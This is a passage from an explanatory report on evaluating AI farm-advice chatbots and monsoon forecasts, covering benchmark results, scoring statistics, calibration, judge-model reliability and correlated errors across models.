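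Another part of *KrishokChat* tests whether a model holds back an answer when it should. If a farmer writes only that the leaves are turning yellow, the model should ask which crop she means. If she asks for a dose without saying what it is for, the model should decline to give one. The best model responded correctly to 24% of the 323 questions of this kind. The researchers also fine-tuned their own model on questions that always came with an answer, and it responded correctly to only one. They didn't establish why, but the model had probably learned to answer everything. Digital Green's training examples also paired questions with facts to give in reply, so a developer who fine-tunes an adviser on such examples should check that it still asks questions and refuses when it should.

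The high scores on AI AgriBench and the low ones on *KrishokChat* are compatible, because strong models know general agronomy well in English, while older and cheaper models are unreliable on exact chemical advice in Bengali and seldom ask for missing details. Few scores on farm advice have been published for the models released in late 2026. These models would probably do much better on the factual questions, but someone would have to test whether they also ask for the crop, district and growth stage.

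### Typed questions and spoken ones

Most test questions are clearer than the ones farmers ask. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a test of how well advisers find the right document, began with 400 questions adapted from farmers' own. Three people independently chose the document that answered each question, and the researchers dropped 100 questions on which no two people agreed. AI AgriBench similarly kept only the 416 of 951 questions that every reviewer had rated good. This filtering makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it also removes vague questions and disputed answers, where an adviser is most likely to go wrong.

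The safety questions in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* use product codes and official variety names, and they share 1.6 times as much wording with the right document as the farmers' questions do. The search therefore finds those documents easily. It would be less likely to find the right document if a farmer asked for "the blue powder for rice".

Farmers also leave details out of their questions. In *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes another Bengali adviser, 30 of 200 real questions named no crop. A simple rule that checked for a crop stopped all 30 and asked for more information. A language model without this rule stopped only 10% of the 200, so it missed at least ten of the 30.

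Transcribing farmers' speech introduces further errors. In *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) studied recordings that farmers had sent to FarmerChat in Hindi, Telugu and Odia. The software often replaced Hindi farming words with similar-sounding ones. It transcribed *davā* (medicine or pesticide) as *dāvā* (a claim) 335 times, and it also turned *ropne* (to transplant) into *rokne* (to stop). About one recording in five had more than one speaker, often because a relative or extension worker was helping, and the software could mix their words into the farmer's question.

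The transcript lost the point of the question in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest. A language model made these judgements, so the figures are approximate. FarmerChat's existing system had no step to catch a bad transcript.

Speech recognition errors can matter more than the errors a typed test finds. If an adviser answers 98% of typed questions correctly, but speech recognition loses the meaning of 6% of spoken ones, only about 92% of callers (0.94 × 0.98) get a correct answer to the question they asked. A typed test would find only about a quarter of the failures.

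Standard scores for speech recognition can also mislead because they count every wrong word equally. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) introduced a score that gives farming words more weight. The system that made the fewest word errors in Hindi ranked fifth on this measure. For a phone service, the best test is to play real recordings through the whole system and grade what the caller hears. Repeating the test with careful human transcripts of the same questions would show how many of the errors come from speech recognition.

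### Testing the service around the model

Such problems are one reason to test more than the language model. Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues, in *Beyond the model* (2026), an article for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describe a proposal for evaluation at three levels, which came out of a webinar in November 2025:

- **Model:** whether the language model has the right facts and reasons well.
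- **System:** whether farmers find the service relevant, understandable and easy to use.
- **Process:** who governs the service, how they manage its risks, and what part human experts play.

The article's main example is Precision Development, a non-profit that works with governments on digital farm advice. To test the model, experts approve a set of reference answers, a language model scores the adviser's replies against them, and an expert rescores some of the replies as a check. Staff then watch farmers use the service, survey them, and try out different versions. In one of its apps, people had trouble checking prices or changing the language because they tapped the labels instead of the icons beside them, a problem that no set of questions and answers would have revealed.

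Precision Development's third part covers response times, outages and how the software handles errors. Kpodo and colleagues present this as an example of the process level, but it fits poorly because a service can run without interruption and still have nobody responsible for withdrawing a dangerous recommendation. Evaluators who adopt the framework would need to check separately who can withdraw one and how quickly.

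Kpodo and colleagues also want results for women and other groups reported separately. An accuracy score can miss advice that is true but of little use to the person asking. In *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, a small test of five older models, Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo asked about tools that would reduce women's workload in India. Three of the models mainly suggested hand weeders and basic seed planters. Those replies would pass a fact-check, but motorized tools would save more labour.

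### How many answers it takes to rule out a rare severe error

A 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, lost about 25 acres of sesame seedlings after following a chatbot's herbicide advice, according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* reports that he had followed its advice successfully for months. His farm was larger than most smallholdings, but coming to trust a chatbot this way could be common, and a short test can create the same false confidence if it finds no errors.

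Suppose an adviser makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 answers. The chance that 200 randomly chosen answers contain none is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so a test of that size would usually miss the problem. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs enough error-free answers that an adviser with that rate would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

*(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 2,995*

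Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an evaluator who finds no severe errors in *n* answers can be 95% sure that the true rate of severe errors is below 3 ÷ *n*. The table shows this upper limit for tests of different sizes. The last column multiplies the limit by the 7.2 million questions that India's Bharat-VISTAAR answered in about five months.

| Answers checked, none with a severe error | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors in 7.2 million answers |
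|---|---|---|
| 114 (the size of the Kenya and India set) | 1 in 38 | about 189,000 |
| 416 (the size of AI AgriBench) | 1 in 139 | about 52,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7,200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 720 |

If one severe error turns up, the evaluator needs about 4,740 answers in total to support the same claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Developers would try to fix the error first, but the fix changes the adviser, so the count should start again, preferably with new questions.

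The rule also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what farmers ask and that each is a separate test. The 11,224 treatment questions in *KrishokChat* are rewordings of 1,440 basic ones for different dialects, speakers and situations. An adviser that gets one version wrong will probably get others wrong too, so 3,000 reworded questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 different ones.

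Even 3,000 good answers support a claim only about the average error rate. Suppose a service covers 10 crops in 20 districts and 3 languages, which makes 600 combinations. A separate guarantee for each would take 1.8 million answers, while 3,000 spread evenly would give each combination only five. If one combination had a severe error rate of 20% and the others had none, the average would be 1 in 3,000, well below the limit, even though one in five answers to farmers in that combination could ruin them. There is also a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five test answers for that combination would contain no severe error.

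Existing question sets are far too small to support a separate guarantee for each combination of crop and topic. CGIAR, an international network of farm research centres, has one of the larger sets. Its *Agronomic Q&A Dataset Dashboard* lists 4,658 pairs of questions and answers in 11 crop categories and 9 topics, an average of about 47 per combination. A perfect score on 47 questions shows only that the error rate is below about 6%.

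Evaluators can reduce the number of answers they need by testing only the questions that could lead to a severe error. If those are a tenth of all questions, 300 error-free answers to them would show that their error rate is below 1%, or below 1 in 1,000 across all questions. This works only if the other nine-tenths are safe, and a wrong answer about when to plant can also ruin a crop. Evaluators can also test languages separately from farming knowledge. The right amount of urea doesn't depend on the language of the question, so agronomists can check it once, and speakers of each language can then check whether the amount and the conditions are still correct after translation.

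For most combinations of crop, district and language, a developer still won't be able to show that severe errors are rare. The developer can say so, and in those cases either limit risky advice to what an agronomist has checked or pass the questions to a person.

### Using a language model to score the answers

If an agronomist needs five minutes to check an answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Most evaluators therefore use another language model as a judge. AI AgriBench uses a panel of three. A judge model can mark thousands of answers overnight, but it may miss the errors that matter most.

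Evidence is mixed on how well judges agree with experts. When Li and colleagues checked the judge for Pezego, their adviser in Ghana, against human experts on 135 pest reports, agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Collis and colleagues found that a judge's average scores were similar to those of agronomists, but its scores for individual answers had only a low to medium correlation with theirs. Such a judge can help assess an adviser's overall quality, but it is poor at finding the few bad answers.

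*KrishokChat* shows that an AI judge can be too generous. GPT-4o Mini gave Gemini-2.5-FL's replies to general farming questions an average of 4.96 out of 5 for helpfulness and almost exactly 5 for safety. An automatic check found unsupported numbers in 37% of the same replies. Some of those numbers may have been right, and the questions didn't ask about chemicals, but the near-perfect scores suggest that the judge didn't detect the problem.

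DG-EVAL also depends on a language model. Digital Green acknowledges that using GPT-4o to rate the conversational style of OpenAI models could favour them, but says its recall and precision scores are unaffected because they are based on expert answers. That is only partly right, because a language model still splits the answers into facts and decides which ones match. A model used as a judge may also make the same mistakes as the adviser it grades.

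An evaluator can measure how often a judge misses severe errors by planting some in correct answers. She multiplies a dose by ten in some, swaps in a banned product or removes an essential warning in others, and mixes them in with the rest. If the judge catches all 60 planted errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate for errors like these. If it catches only half and then passes 3,000 answers without flagging any, the evaluator can conclude only that the rate of severe errors is below about 1 in 500.

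## Overconfidence in answers and forecasts

Even when an evaluator has measured an adviser's error rate, a farmer can't tell which of its answers are wrong. The adviser could help by indicating how sure it is of each answer, provided those indications are accurate.

Overconfidence means implying more certainty than the record justifies, and it is separate from inaccuracy. Suppose a chatbot diagnoses crop diseases correctly 60% of the time and states its confidence as 60%. It is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a farmer can treat its diagnosis as a lead and ask someone else before buying a spray. Another chatbot is right 90% of the time but states its confidence as 99%. It makes ten times as many mistakes as a farmer would expect from that figure, and she has little reason to check any of them.

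### How to measure calibration

To check calibration, an evaluator groups predictions by their stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. The table shows this for 100 invented forecasts of rain.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. If a service is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Here the service is overconfident because its stated probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%, so the left-hand point is above the diagonal and the right-hand point is below it.

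The Brier score reduces the whole record to one number. For each forecast, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. In the table, 56 of the 10% and 90% forecasts pointed the right way and 24 pointed the wrong way, so:

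*Brier score = (56 × 0.01 + 24 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.25*

Someone who gave a 50% chance every day would also score 0.25. The forecasts contain information, since it rained more than twice as often after a 90% forecast as after a 10% one, but on this measure overconfidence cancels out all of its value. If the service replaced 10% with 30% and 90% with 70%, its score would improve to 0.218. This correction would require only a record of past forecasts and past rain, not a better weather model.

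The person who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated in this example, because it rained half the time, but her forecasts are useless. An evaluator should therefore report a reliability diagram together with a score that measures how well the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Both need many forecasts. If a calibrated service forecasts a 90% chance of rain 40 times, it will usually rain on 32 to 39 of those occasions, so rain on only 28 is a clear sign of overconfidence. With only ten such forecasts, it would rain seven times or fewer about 7% of the time even if the service were calibrated.

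### Why a probability can be better than an instruction

Suppose that planting early gains a farmer 20 if the rains continue. If they stop, she loses her seed. This false start costs 80 for a farmer with no savings, who has to borrow to replant, and 40 for a neighbour whose husband has a job in town. Each should plant early only if:

*chance of a false start < gain ÷ (gain + loss)*

| | Loss from a false start | Cut-off | Average result of planting at 30% risk |
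|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer with no savings | 80 | 20% | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 80 = −10 |
| Neighbour with a second income | 40 | 33% | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = +2 |

At a 30% risk, the farmer with no savings should wait and her neighbour should plant. A message telling everyone to plant would cost the poorer farmer 10 on average, while a message telling everyone to wait would cost her neighbour 2. The forecaster doesn't know who has savings, so no single instruction can suit both. If both women know the risk is 30%, each can make the right choice for herself.

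Aitken and colleagues state the general version of this result as Proposition 1. If a forecast is calibrated, giving farmers the probabilities leaves each of them at least as well off, on average, as giving them a yes-or-no message based on those probabilities. The reasoning, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, is that a farmer can always turn a probability into a yes or no, but not the reverse.

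The result depends on how well the forecaster is calibrated. If he says the risk is 10% when it is really 30%, both women will plant, and the poorer one will lose 10 on average, as she would have by following the bad instruction. If he says 50%, both will wait, and the only loss is the 2 the neighbour would have gained by planting. In this example, understating the risk does five times as much damage as overstating it, and the poorer farmer bears that larger loss.

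The argument also depends on farmers understanding the numbers, and Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that how well people understand them varies with the wording and the setting. It has little force where the right choice is the same for everyone. For example, an adviser can tell farmers not to use a banned pesticide without giving them the odds.

### Forecasting the start of the monsoon

Indian farmers who depend on rain need to know when the monsoon will properly begin where they live. The forecasts for 2025 used a definition designed for planting. Roughly, the monsoon starts on the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least the typical amount of rain for the place, as long as no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Nobody can be certain that the first good rain meets this definition until a month later.

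*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) used a similar definition to test six AI weather models and one conventional model. At up to 15 days ahead, most of the models predicted the date for central India about two days more accurately than the historical average did. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most did only as well as the average or worse.

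The models' probabilities were less reliable than their dates. To get a probability, forecasters run a model many times and count the runs in which the monsoon starts in a given week. If it starts that week in 27 of 30 runs, the raw probability is 90%. Masiwal and colleagues found that the models were generally overconfident. One likely reason is that the runs are too similar, so they show the same week even when the real weather is uncertain. Another is that AI models can't yet predict rainfall accurately far enough ahead to rule out a later dry spell, so some of the onsets they predict are false starts.

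Correcting overconfidence requires past cases, and each place has only one monsoon onset a year. Most of the models were trained on weather data up to about 2018, which left at most six later onsets for a fair test. The researchers therefore also ran the freely available models on data from 1965 to 1978, a period that predates the models' training data but also predates good satellite observations.

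### The baseline that changes as dry weeks pass

Aitken and colleagues used 124 years of rain-gauge records to estimate what farmers already know. Their baseline starts with the historical chance of onset in each week, then updates it for every week without onset:

*chance of onset next week, if it hasn't happened yet = historical chance for that week ÷ historical chance of no onset so far*

In the example from about 18° north, the rains had still not started by 26 June in about 21% of years. For a farmer still waiting on that date, the chance that they start in the following week is therefore about 42%, rather than the historical 9% calculated across all years.

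The 9% figure is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because over all years the rains start in that week about 9% of the time. But it is the wrong figure for a farmer whose field is still dry on 26 June. If she believes it, she may give up on the season and look for work in a city, even though the rains are quite likely to come within days.

Proposition 2 shows that this can't happen if a forecast (1) is calibrated and (2) includes everything farmers assume the forecaster has taken into account. Under those conditions, no farmer is worse off on average for receiving the forecast, though a farmer can gain only if it also contains something new to her. Condition (2) protects farmers who take a forecast at face value and drop their own estimate. Forecasters can meet it only approximately, since they can't include everything that millions of farmers have noticed about their local weather.

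The AI models failed this test when used on their own. The updated baseline beat the raw probabilities from NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning. Even after the researchers corrected NeuralGCM's overconfidence, the baseline was better on some measures at longer lead times. They concluded that AI forecasts for more than a week ahead should not go to farmers without further work.

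### The blended forecast

They solved this by combining the baseline with NeuralGCM and AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A regression predicts whether the monsoon will start in the first, second, third or fourth week, or later. For each week, it uses the updated historical chance, along with the wettest five days and the driest ten days in each AI model's forecast.

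The regression weights each input by how well it predicted past onsets. An AI forecast of heavy rain next week counts for a lot if the monsoon usually starts around then. It counts for less early in the season, when a dry spell often follows the first rain. An AI forecast of dry weather four weeks ahead counts for less than the historical record. Fitting the regression to real onsets also makes the probabilities match how often the monsoon actually started.

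In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, each year's forecasts came from a regression fitted to the other years. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than the updated baseline's. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted to four weeks. In the 1965 to 1978 data, the advantage was smaller and lasted only three weeks. The blend was well calibrated in both periods.

These results may make the forecasts look slightly better than they are. The AI models were trained on weather from many of the test years, and the researchers chose both the models and the form of the regression partly because they did well in those years. Aitken and colleagues give reasons to think the effect is small. The 2025 season was a cleaner test because they publicly archived each forecast as they produced it.

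### What farmers received in 2025

In 2024, a pilot in India texted the India Meteorological Department's forecasts of total seasonal rainfall to 8.6 million farmers, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. In 2025, the agriculture ministry sent the blended forecasts of local onset every week to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Precision Development led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers.

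The season was hard to predict. The monsoon reached the southern tip of India on 24 May, eight days early, but by 29 May it had stalled, and it did not advance again for more than two weeks. Many people farther north expected an early start, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation of the models. A farmer who planted on that expectation risked losing her seed. The blended forecasts predicted the pause.

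The blended forecasts had a Brier score about 20% better than the fixed historical average, and they also beat the updated baseline. The 20% gain is partly due to the historical average doing badly in a year of unusual weather. The blend itself was about as accurate as usual, which is still a good result in such a year.

For some farmers, though, the messages came too late. Forecasts went to 28 areas, and in seven of them the rains had already started, by the planting definition, before the first message. In five more, farmers got one message between one and three days after the start. The late messages went out because the ministry kept sending forecasts until the Meteorological Department, which uses a different definition, had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of an area. Aitken and colleagues left these forecasts out of the score because they don't measure the model's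 quality. An evaluator looking for harm should count them, because a farmer who trusted a late message might have waited when she should have been planting.

The areas were also about 200 km across. A forecast can be calibrated for an area that large and still be wrong for a village at its edge, and the score would not show this.

A single season also cannot show whether the probabilities were right. The same pause affected all the areas, so their forecasts are closer to one test than to 28 separate tests. The season would have looked the same if the blend had given the pause an 80% chance when the correct figure was 60%.

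Farmers may draw stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more lucrative crops because of the forecast. He told the Chicago institute that it had been accurate and that he would rely on such information in future. That may be the right decision, but a forecast with an 80% chance of being correct will be wrong one year in five, and a farmer who has only seen it succeed may not be prepared for that. According to Agri Times, surveys found that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions. This is a good sign only if the odds were right and farmers understood them.

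### The El Niño season of 2026

In 2026 the Meteorological Department launched its own system. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one union territory, mainly in areas where farmers depend on rain. Every Wednesday it gives the probability of monsoon onset for up to four weeks ahead. The department planned to send these forecasts to farmers through the agriculture ministry's software and Agri Stack, the government's digital system for farming. It is unclear how many farmers received them.

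The year was a severe test because forecasters expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that often weakens the monsoon. Rainfall in June was 33% below normal. By 8 July the overall shortfall had narrowed to 24%, and the number of districts short of rain had fallen from 262 to 178, according to Governance Now's *Centre intensifies preparedness as El Niño threat looms* (2026).

The department does not appear to have published a score for the new forecasts. At the launch, the minister for earth sciences put the model's error at around four days, according to Outlook Business. He gave this figure before the 2026 season began, so it doesn't show how the forecasts did that year. It also doesn't measure calibration. A model whose dates are off by four days on average could give its most likely week a 60% chance or a 95% chance, and only one of those could be right. A single figure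 also doesn't show how much less accurate the forecasts are four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

The new forecasts have about 114 blocks for every area in the 2025 system. This extra detail could fix the problem of villages at the edge of a large area, but only if it is accurate. If it is, neighbouring blocks with different probabilities should have different weather reasonably often.

A separate forecast drew most of the criticism that year. On 15 May the department predicted that the monsoon would reach the coast of Kerala on 26 May. It arrived nine days late, on 4 June. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, argue that if a forecast for a whole coastline can be nine days out, the error for a single farmer's field must be larger. That is probably true of any single date, but the Kerala forecast was not one of the block-level forecasts, so it is not evidence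 of how accurate they were.

The miss doesn't prove that the department was overconfident, either. It gives its Kerala date with a margin of four days, and according to Asian Age's *Monsoon* (2026), this was only its second failure in 21 years, so the margin has held about nine years in ten. That would be an excellent record for a range described as 90% likely, but any farmers who took the margin as a guarantee were misled. The department could prevent this by stating the probability.

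The 2026 seasonal forecast shows how much a single figure can leave out. On 29 May the department predicted rainfall of 90% of the long-term average, give or take about 4%. Saha and colleagues point out that this sounds like a mild shortfall. But the same forecast gave a 60% chance of a deficient season, the driest of the department's five categories, and an 84% chance of rainfall in the below-normal category or drier. The 60% chance of a deficient season was a reason to choose a crop that needs less water, but a farmer who heard only "90% of average" might have planted as usual.

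Anyone with the weekly block forecasts and the rain-gauge records could score the 2026 system. The updated baseline is the right comparison, because a fixed historical average would again do badly in an unusual year and make almost any forecast look good. Aitken and colleagues planned to archive their own blended forecasts through the 2026 season, so it should also be possible to compare the two systems on the same weather.

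### How sure a chatbot sounds

Chatbots rarely give a probability, so a farmer has to judge how reliable an answer is from its tone. Tone is a poor guide, because a language model can write fluently even when the dose it recommends is wrong.

The farmer in Chuzhou who lost his sesame had judged his chatbot by its record. The case comes from press reports published in August 2026, and one case can't show how common such losses are. But a good record can mislead anyone. If a farmer has followed 40 answers and all were good, the rule of three implies that up to 7.5% of the chatbot's answers could still be bad. And if those 40 were about watering and planting dates, they are hardly any evidence about its herbicide advice. The Chuzhou farmer needed a sign that the herbicide answer was less certain than the others.

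If a chatbot ends every answer with advice to consult a local expert, that advice doesn't help the farmer tell a correct answer from a ruinous one. It is cautious but uninformative, like always forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Where extension agents are scarce, the farmer probably can't follow the advice anyway.

A chatbot can also turn a calibrated forecast into an overconfident answer. If the weather service gives a 60% chance of steady rain and the chatbot replies "plant on Thursday", the farmer doesn't learn that there is a 40% chance steady rain won't come. Evaluators can test for this by giving the chatbot forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% for the same field and checking whether its answers still tell the farmer how likely rain is, including after translation.

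To test the chatbot's own confidence, an evaluator can ask it to give a probability with each answer. She can also ask the same question 20 times in different words and count how often the recommendation stays the same, though a model that has learned an outdated dose may repeat it every time. Experts then grade the answers, and she can compare the results with the stated probabilities. An invented example for 1,000 answers:

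| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 630 (90%) | 70 |
| 70% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 |

This chatbot is overconfident in every row, but its confidence is still useful because its answers are wrong more often when its confidence is lower. If the developer sent every answer with confidence below 95% to an agronomist, she would see 300 questions and could catch 140 of the 210 errors. The other 70 would reach farmers with the highest confidence attached. If the severe errors are among them, the review will do little to prevent the worst harm, so the evaluator needs to check how severe the errors in the top row are.

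There is little evidence of this kind for farm advisers. DG-EVAL, AI AgriBench and *KrishokChat* mainly grade what an answer contains, so an adviser could do well on all three and still sound equally sure of every answer. Farmers need specific advice, but training a model to score well on DG-EVAL's specificity rating may lead it to give an exact dose where the evidence supports only a range.

### When a chatbot should ask or refuse

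There is more evidence on whether models hold back when they can't safely answer a question, and the results are poor. The best model in *KrishokChat* held back on only 24% of the questions where it should have.

Ordinary test scores may encourage overconfidence. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a request for more details, guessing never lowers the score, but a wrong guess can cost a farmer money. Suppose a right answer is worth $30 to her and a wrong one costs her $60. An answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 60 ÷ (60 + 30), or 67%. A test can apply the same cut-off by giving one point for a right answer, taking away two for a wrong one, and giving zero when the chatbot asks for details or declines to answer.

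Subtracting points for unsupported answers can change which model ranks first. *KrishokChat* tested models on treatment questions without giving them the source passage. Gemini-2.5-FL gave the most correct answers (44%) but also the most answers with unsupported chemicals or doses (16%). If a correct answer earns one point and an unsupported one loses two, Gemini-2.5-FL scores 12 out of 100, behind Gemma-4-26B with 19 and GPT-OSS-120B with 15. This calculation is rough because some of the unsupported treatments may have been legitimate.

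Refusing to answer can also harm a farmer. She may go to a pesticide dealer instead, and if he is as unreliable as the dealers in the Andean study, a chatbot that is right 60% of the time would have served her better. The scoring rule's zero for a refusal is right only if she would otherwise do nothing. If she would go to a bad dealer, the test should give a refusal a negative score.

Asking for a missing detail usually burdens the farmer much less, taking perhaps a minute on the phone. Developers could do this without relying on the language model by extending the simple rule in *KrishokTech*, which checks for a crop, to also check for the district and the growth stage. But such a rule can't detect when the adviser lacks good information about a crop the farmer has named correctly.

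### A trial of stating the risk

A trial now under way in northern Nigeria is testing whether farmers make better decisions when a chatbot tells them the risks. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes the design, which the three researchers at CIMMYT, an international research centre for maize and wheat, registered in June 2026. The trial includes 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, and a computer randomly assigned whole villages to four equal groups. Every household can use a chatbot, in the local language or English, through the messaging app Telegram on an Android phone.

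| Group | What farmers get |
|---|---|
| Point advice | A recommended fertilizer package, rainfall forecasts and expected returns, all as single figures |
| Risk advice | The same, plus how much harvests and prices can vary, and returns under different scenarios |
| Risk advice and video | The same as the risk advice group, plus a short video on risk and on how to ask the chatbot about it |
| Risk advice and game | The same as the risk advice group, plus a game with real incentives in which farmers invest in fertilizer, see what they earn, and get encouragement to ask the chatbot about the odds |

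The study includes the game because a chatbot's information about risk doesn't help a farmer who doesn't think to ask for it. The video group covers roughly the same material in about the same time, so comparing the game and video groups should show whether practising with uncertain returns works better than hearing about them.

The researchers will measure farmers' yields and profits, how much fertilizer they buy, and how they use it. They will also measure how much farmers trust the advice and how well they understand risk. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

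All four groups have a chatbot, so the trial can compare ways of giving advice but can't show whether farmers are better or worse off with a chatbot than without one. The registered outcomes also don't include whether the chatbot's odds are accurate. If it understates the chance of a loss, even farmers who understand the odds perfectly will buy too much fertilizer.

Profits will also depend on the weather and maize prices during the trial, so the researchers could learn more by checking which farmers changed their spending. If the risk advice works, households that couldn't survive a bad season should spend less, while those with savings should spend as much as before or more.

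## Correlated errors across many farmers

Errors are correlated if they tend to affect many farmers, or many models, together. An adviser that harms 2% of its users on average might harm about 2,000 of every 100,000 farmers each season, or it might harm nobody for years and then 40,000 at once. The expected number harmed is 2,000 a season in both cases, but correlation changes how far a given season's total is likely to be from 2,000.

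### The same average with a wider spread

The correlation between two farmers' outcomes, written ρ (rho), is 0 if harm to one is unrelated to harm to the other, and 1 if they always come to harm together. For N farmers with the same average correlation, the effective number of independent cases is:

*effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to Kish (1965). Each farmer's outcome is slightly correlated with those of the N − 1 others, and the divisor measures how much this correlation increases the variance of the total.

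If N is 100,000 and ρ is only 0.01, the divisor is about 1,001 and the effective number is about 100. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, so nearly every season would have between 1,900 and 2,100 harmed farmers. The correlation multiplies the standard deviation by √1,001, to about 1,400. The spread is the same as if the farmers belonged to 100 independent groups of 1,000, and in each group either all or none of the farmers were harmed.

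The table compares three invented services with the same average.

| Pattern of harm | Average per season | Standard deviation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors, about 2,000 farmers every season | 2,000 | 44 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 farmers in two seasons out of three, none in the other | 2,000 | 1,400 | about 100 |
| 40,000 farmers in one season out of 20, none in the others | 2,000 | 8,700 | about 3 |

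Each farmer faces a 2% risk in all three cases, but the consequences of a loss may differ. When losses are scattered, she can borrow from neighbours who had a normal harvest. A relief fund able to help 5,000 farmers would cover everyone harmed in the first two cases. In the third, it would go unused for years and then help one in eight of the farmers harmed.

A test before release could easily miss the third pattern. If an evaluator checks 3,000 answers in one of the 19 good seasons, she will find nothing wrong. Her result applies only to the model, documents and forecast the adviser was using that day.

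### What the users of one service share

A fault can reach many farmers through anything their answers have in common:

| Shared cause | Example of a fault | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It confuses two crops with similar names | Everyone who asks about either crop |
| Prompt, the developer's standing instructions | "Keep answers short" leads the model to drop safety conditions | Potentially every user |
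| Document | A manual has a misplaced decimal point in a dose | Everyone whose question retrieves that page |
| Forecast | The rains appear to have started, then stop | Everyone in the region who asks when to plant |
| Update | A new version stops asking for the growth stage | Every user from that day on |

Even answers tailored to each farmer can rely on shared components. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp adviser that uses readings from sensors in each farmer's field, but every answer depends on the same translator, extension manuals and prompt.

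FarmerChat has answered more than 1.5 million questions in four countries, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. A faulty passage used to answer one question in 1,000 would have affected more than 1,500 answers.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a shared prompt can make a model's errors on different questions correlated. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave small models the same general-knowledge questions up to 100 times. When the model drew each answer separately, an error on one question did not detectably predict an error on another in the same round. When all the questions in a round had the same worked examples in the prompt, some of them tended to go right or wrong together. One model had started copying the answer letters from the examples. Farm advisers don't usually answer multiple-choice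 questions, so the details won't carry over, but a developer who adds a few sample answers to a prompt may be changing thousands of replies on other subjects.

Gaps in training data are harder to fix. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that several models can each be accurate overall yet all fail on the same rare group, because their shared data contain no example of it. Suppose one farm question in 10,000 concerns a particular minor crop, and developers train their models on the same 10,000 random questions. The chance that none concerns that crop is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing the chance below 1% would take about 46,000 questions. Training more models on the original 10,000 would not help. Large language models learn from far more text, so the problem is most likely to affect crops, pests and languages that few people have written about.

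### Whether a second adviser gives a second opinion

A farmer who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps less if both tend to be wrong on the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a task of rating job applicants. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

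Models from the same company, or built on the same base, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company, design and size. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. So a farmer can't tell from the brand whether two chatbots are likely to make the same mistakes.

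Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent models.

To see what this could mean for a farmer, suppose two chatbots each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to spray now, and each is wrong 8% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is:

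*0.08² + ρ × 0.08 × 0.92*

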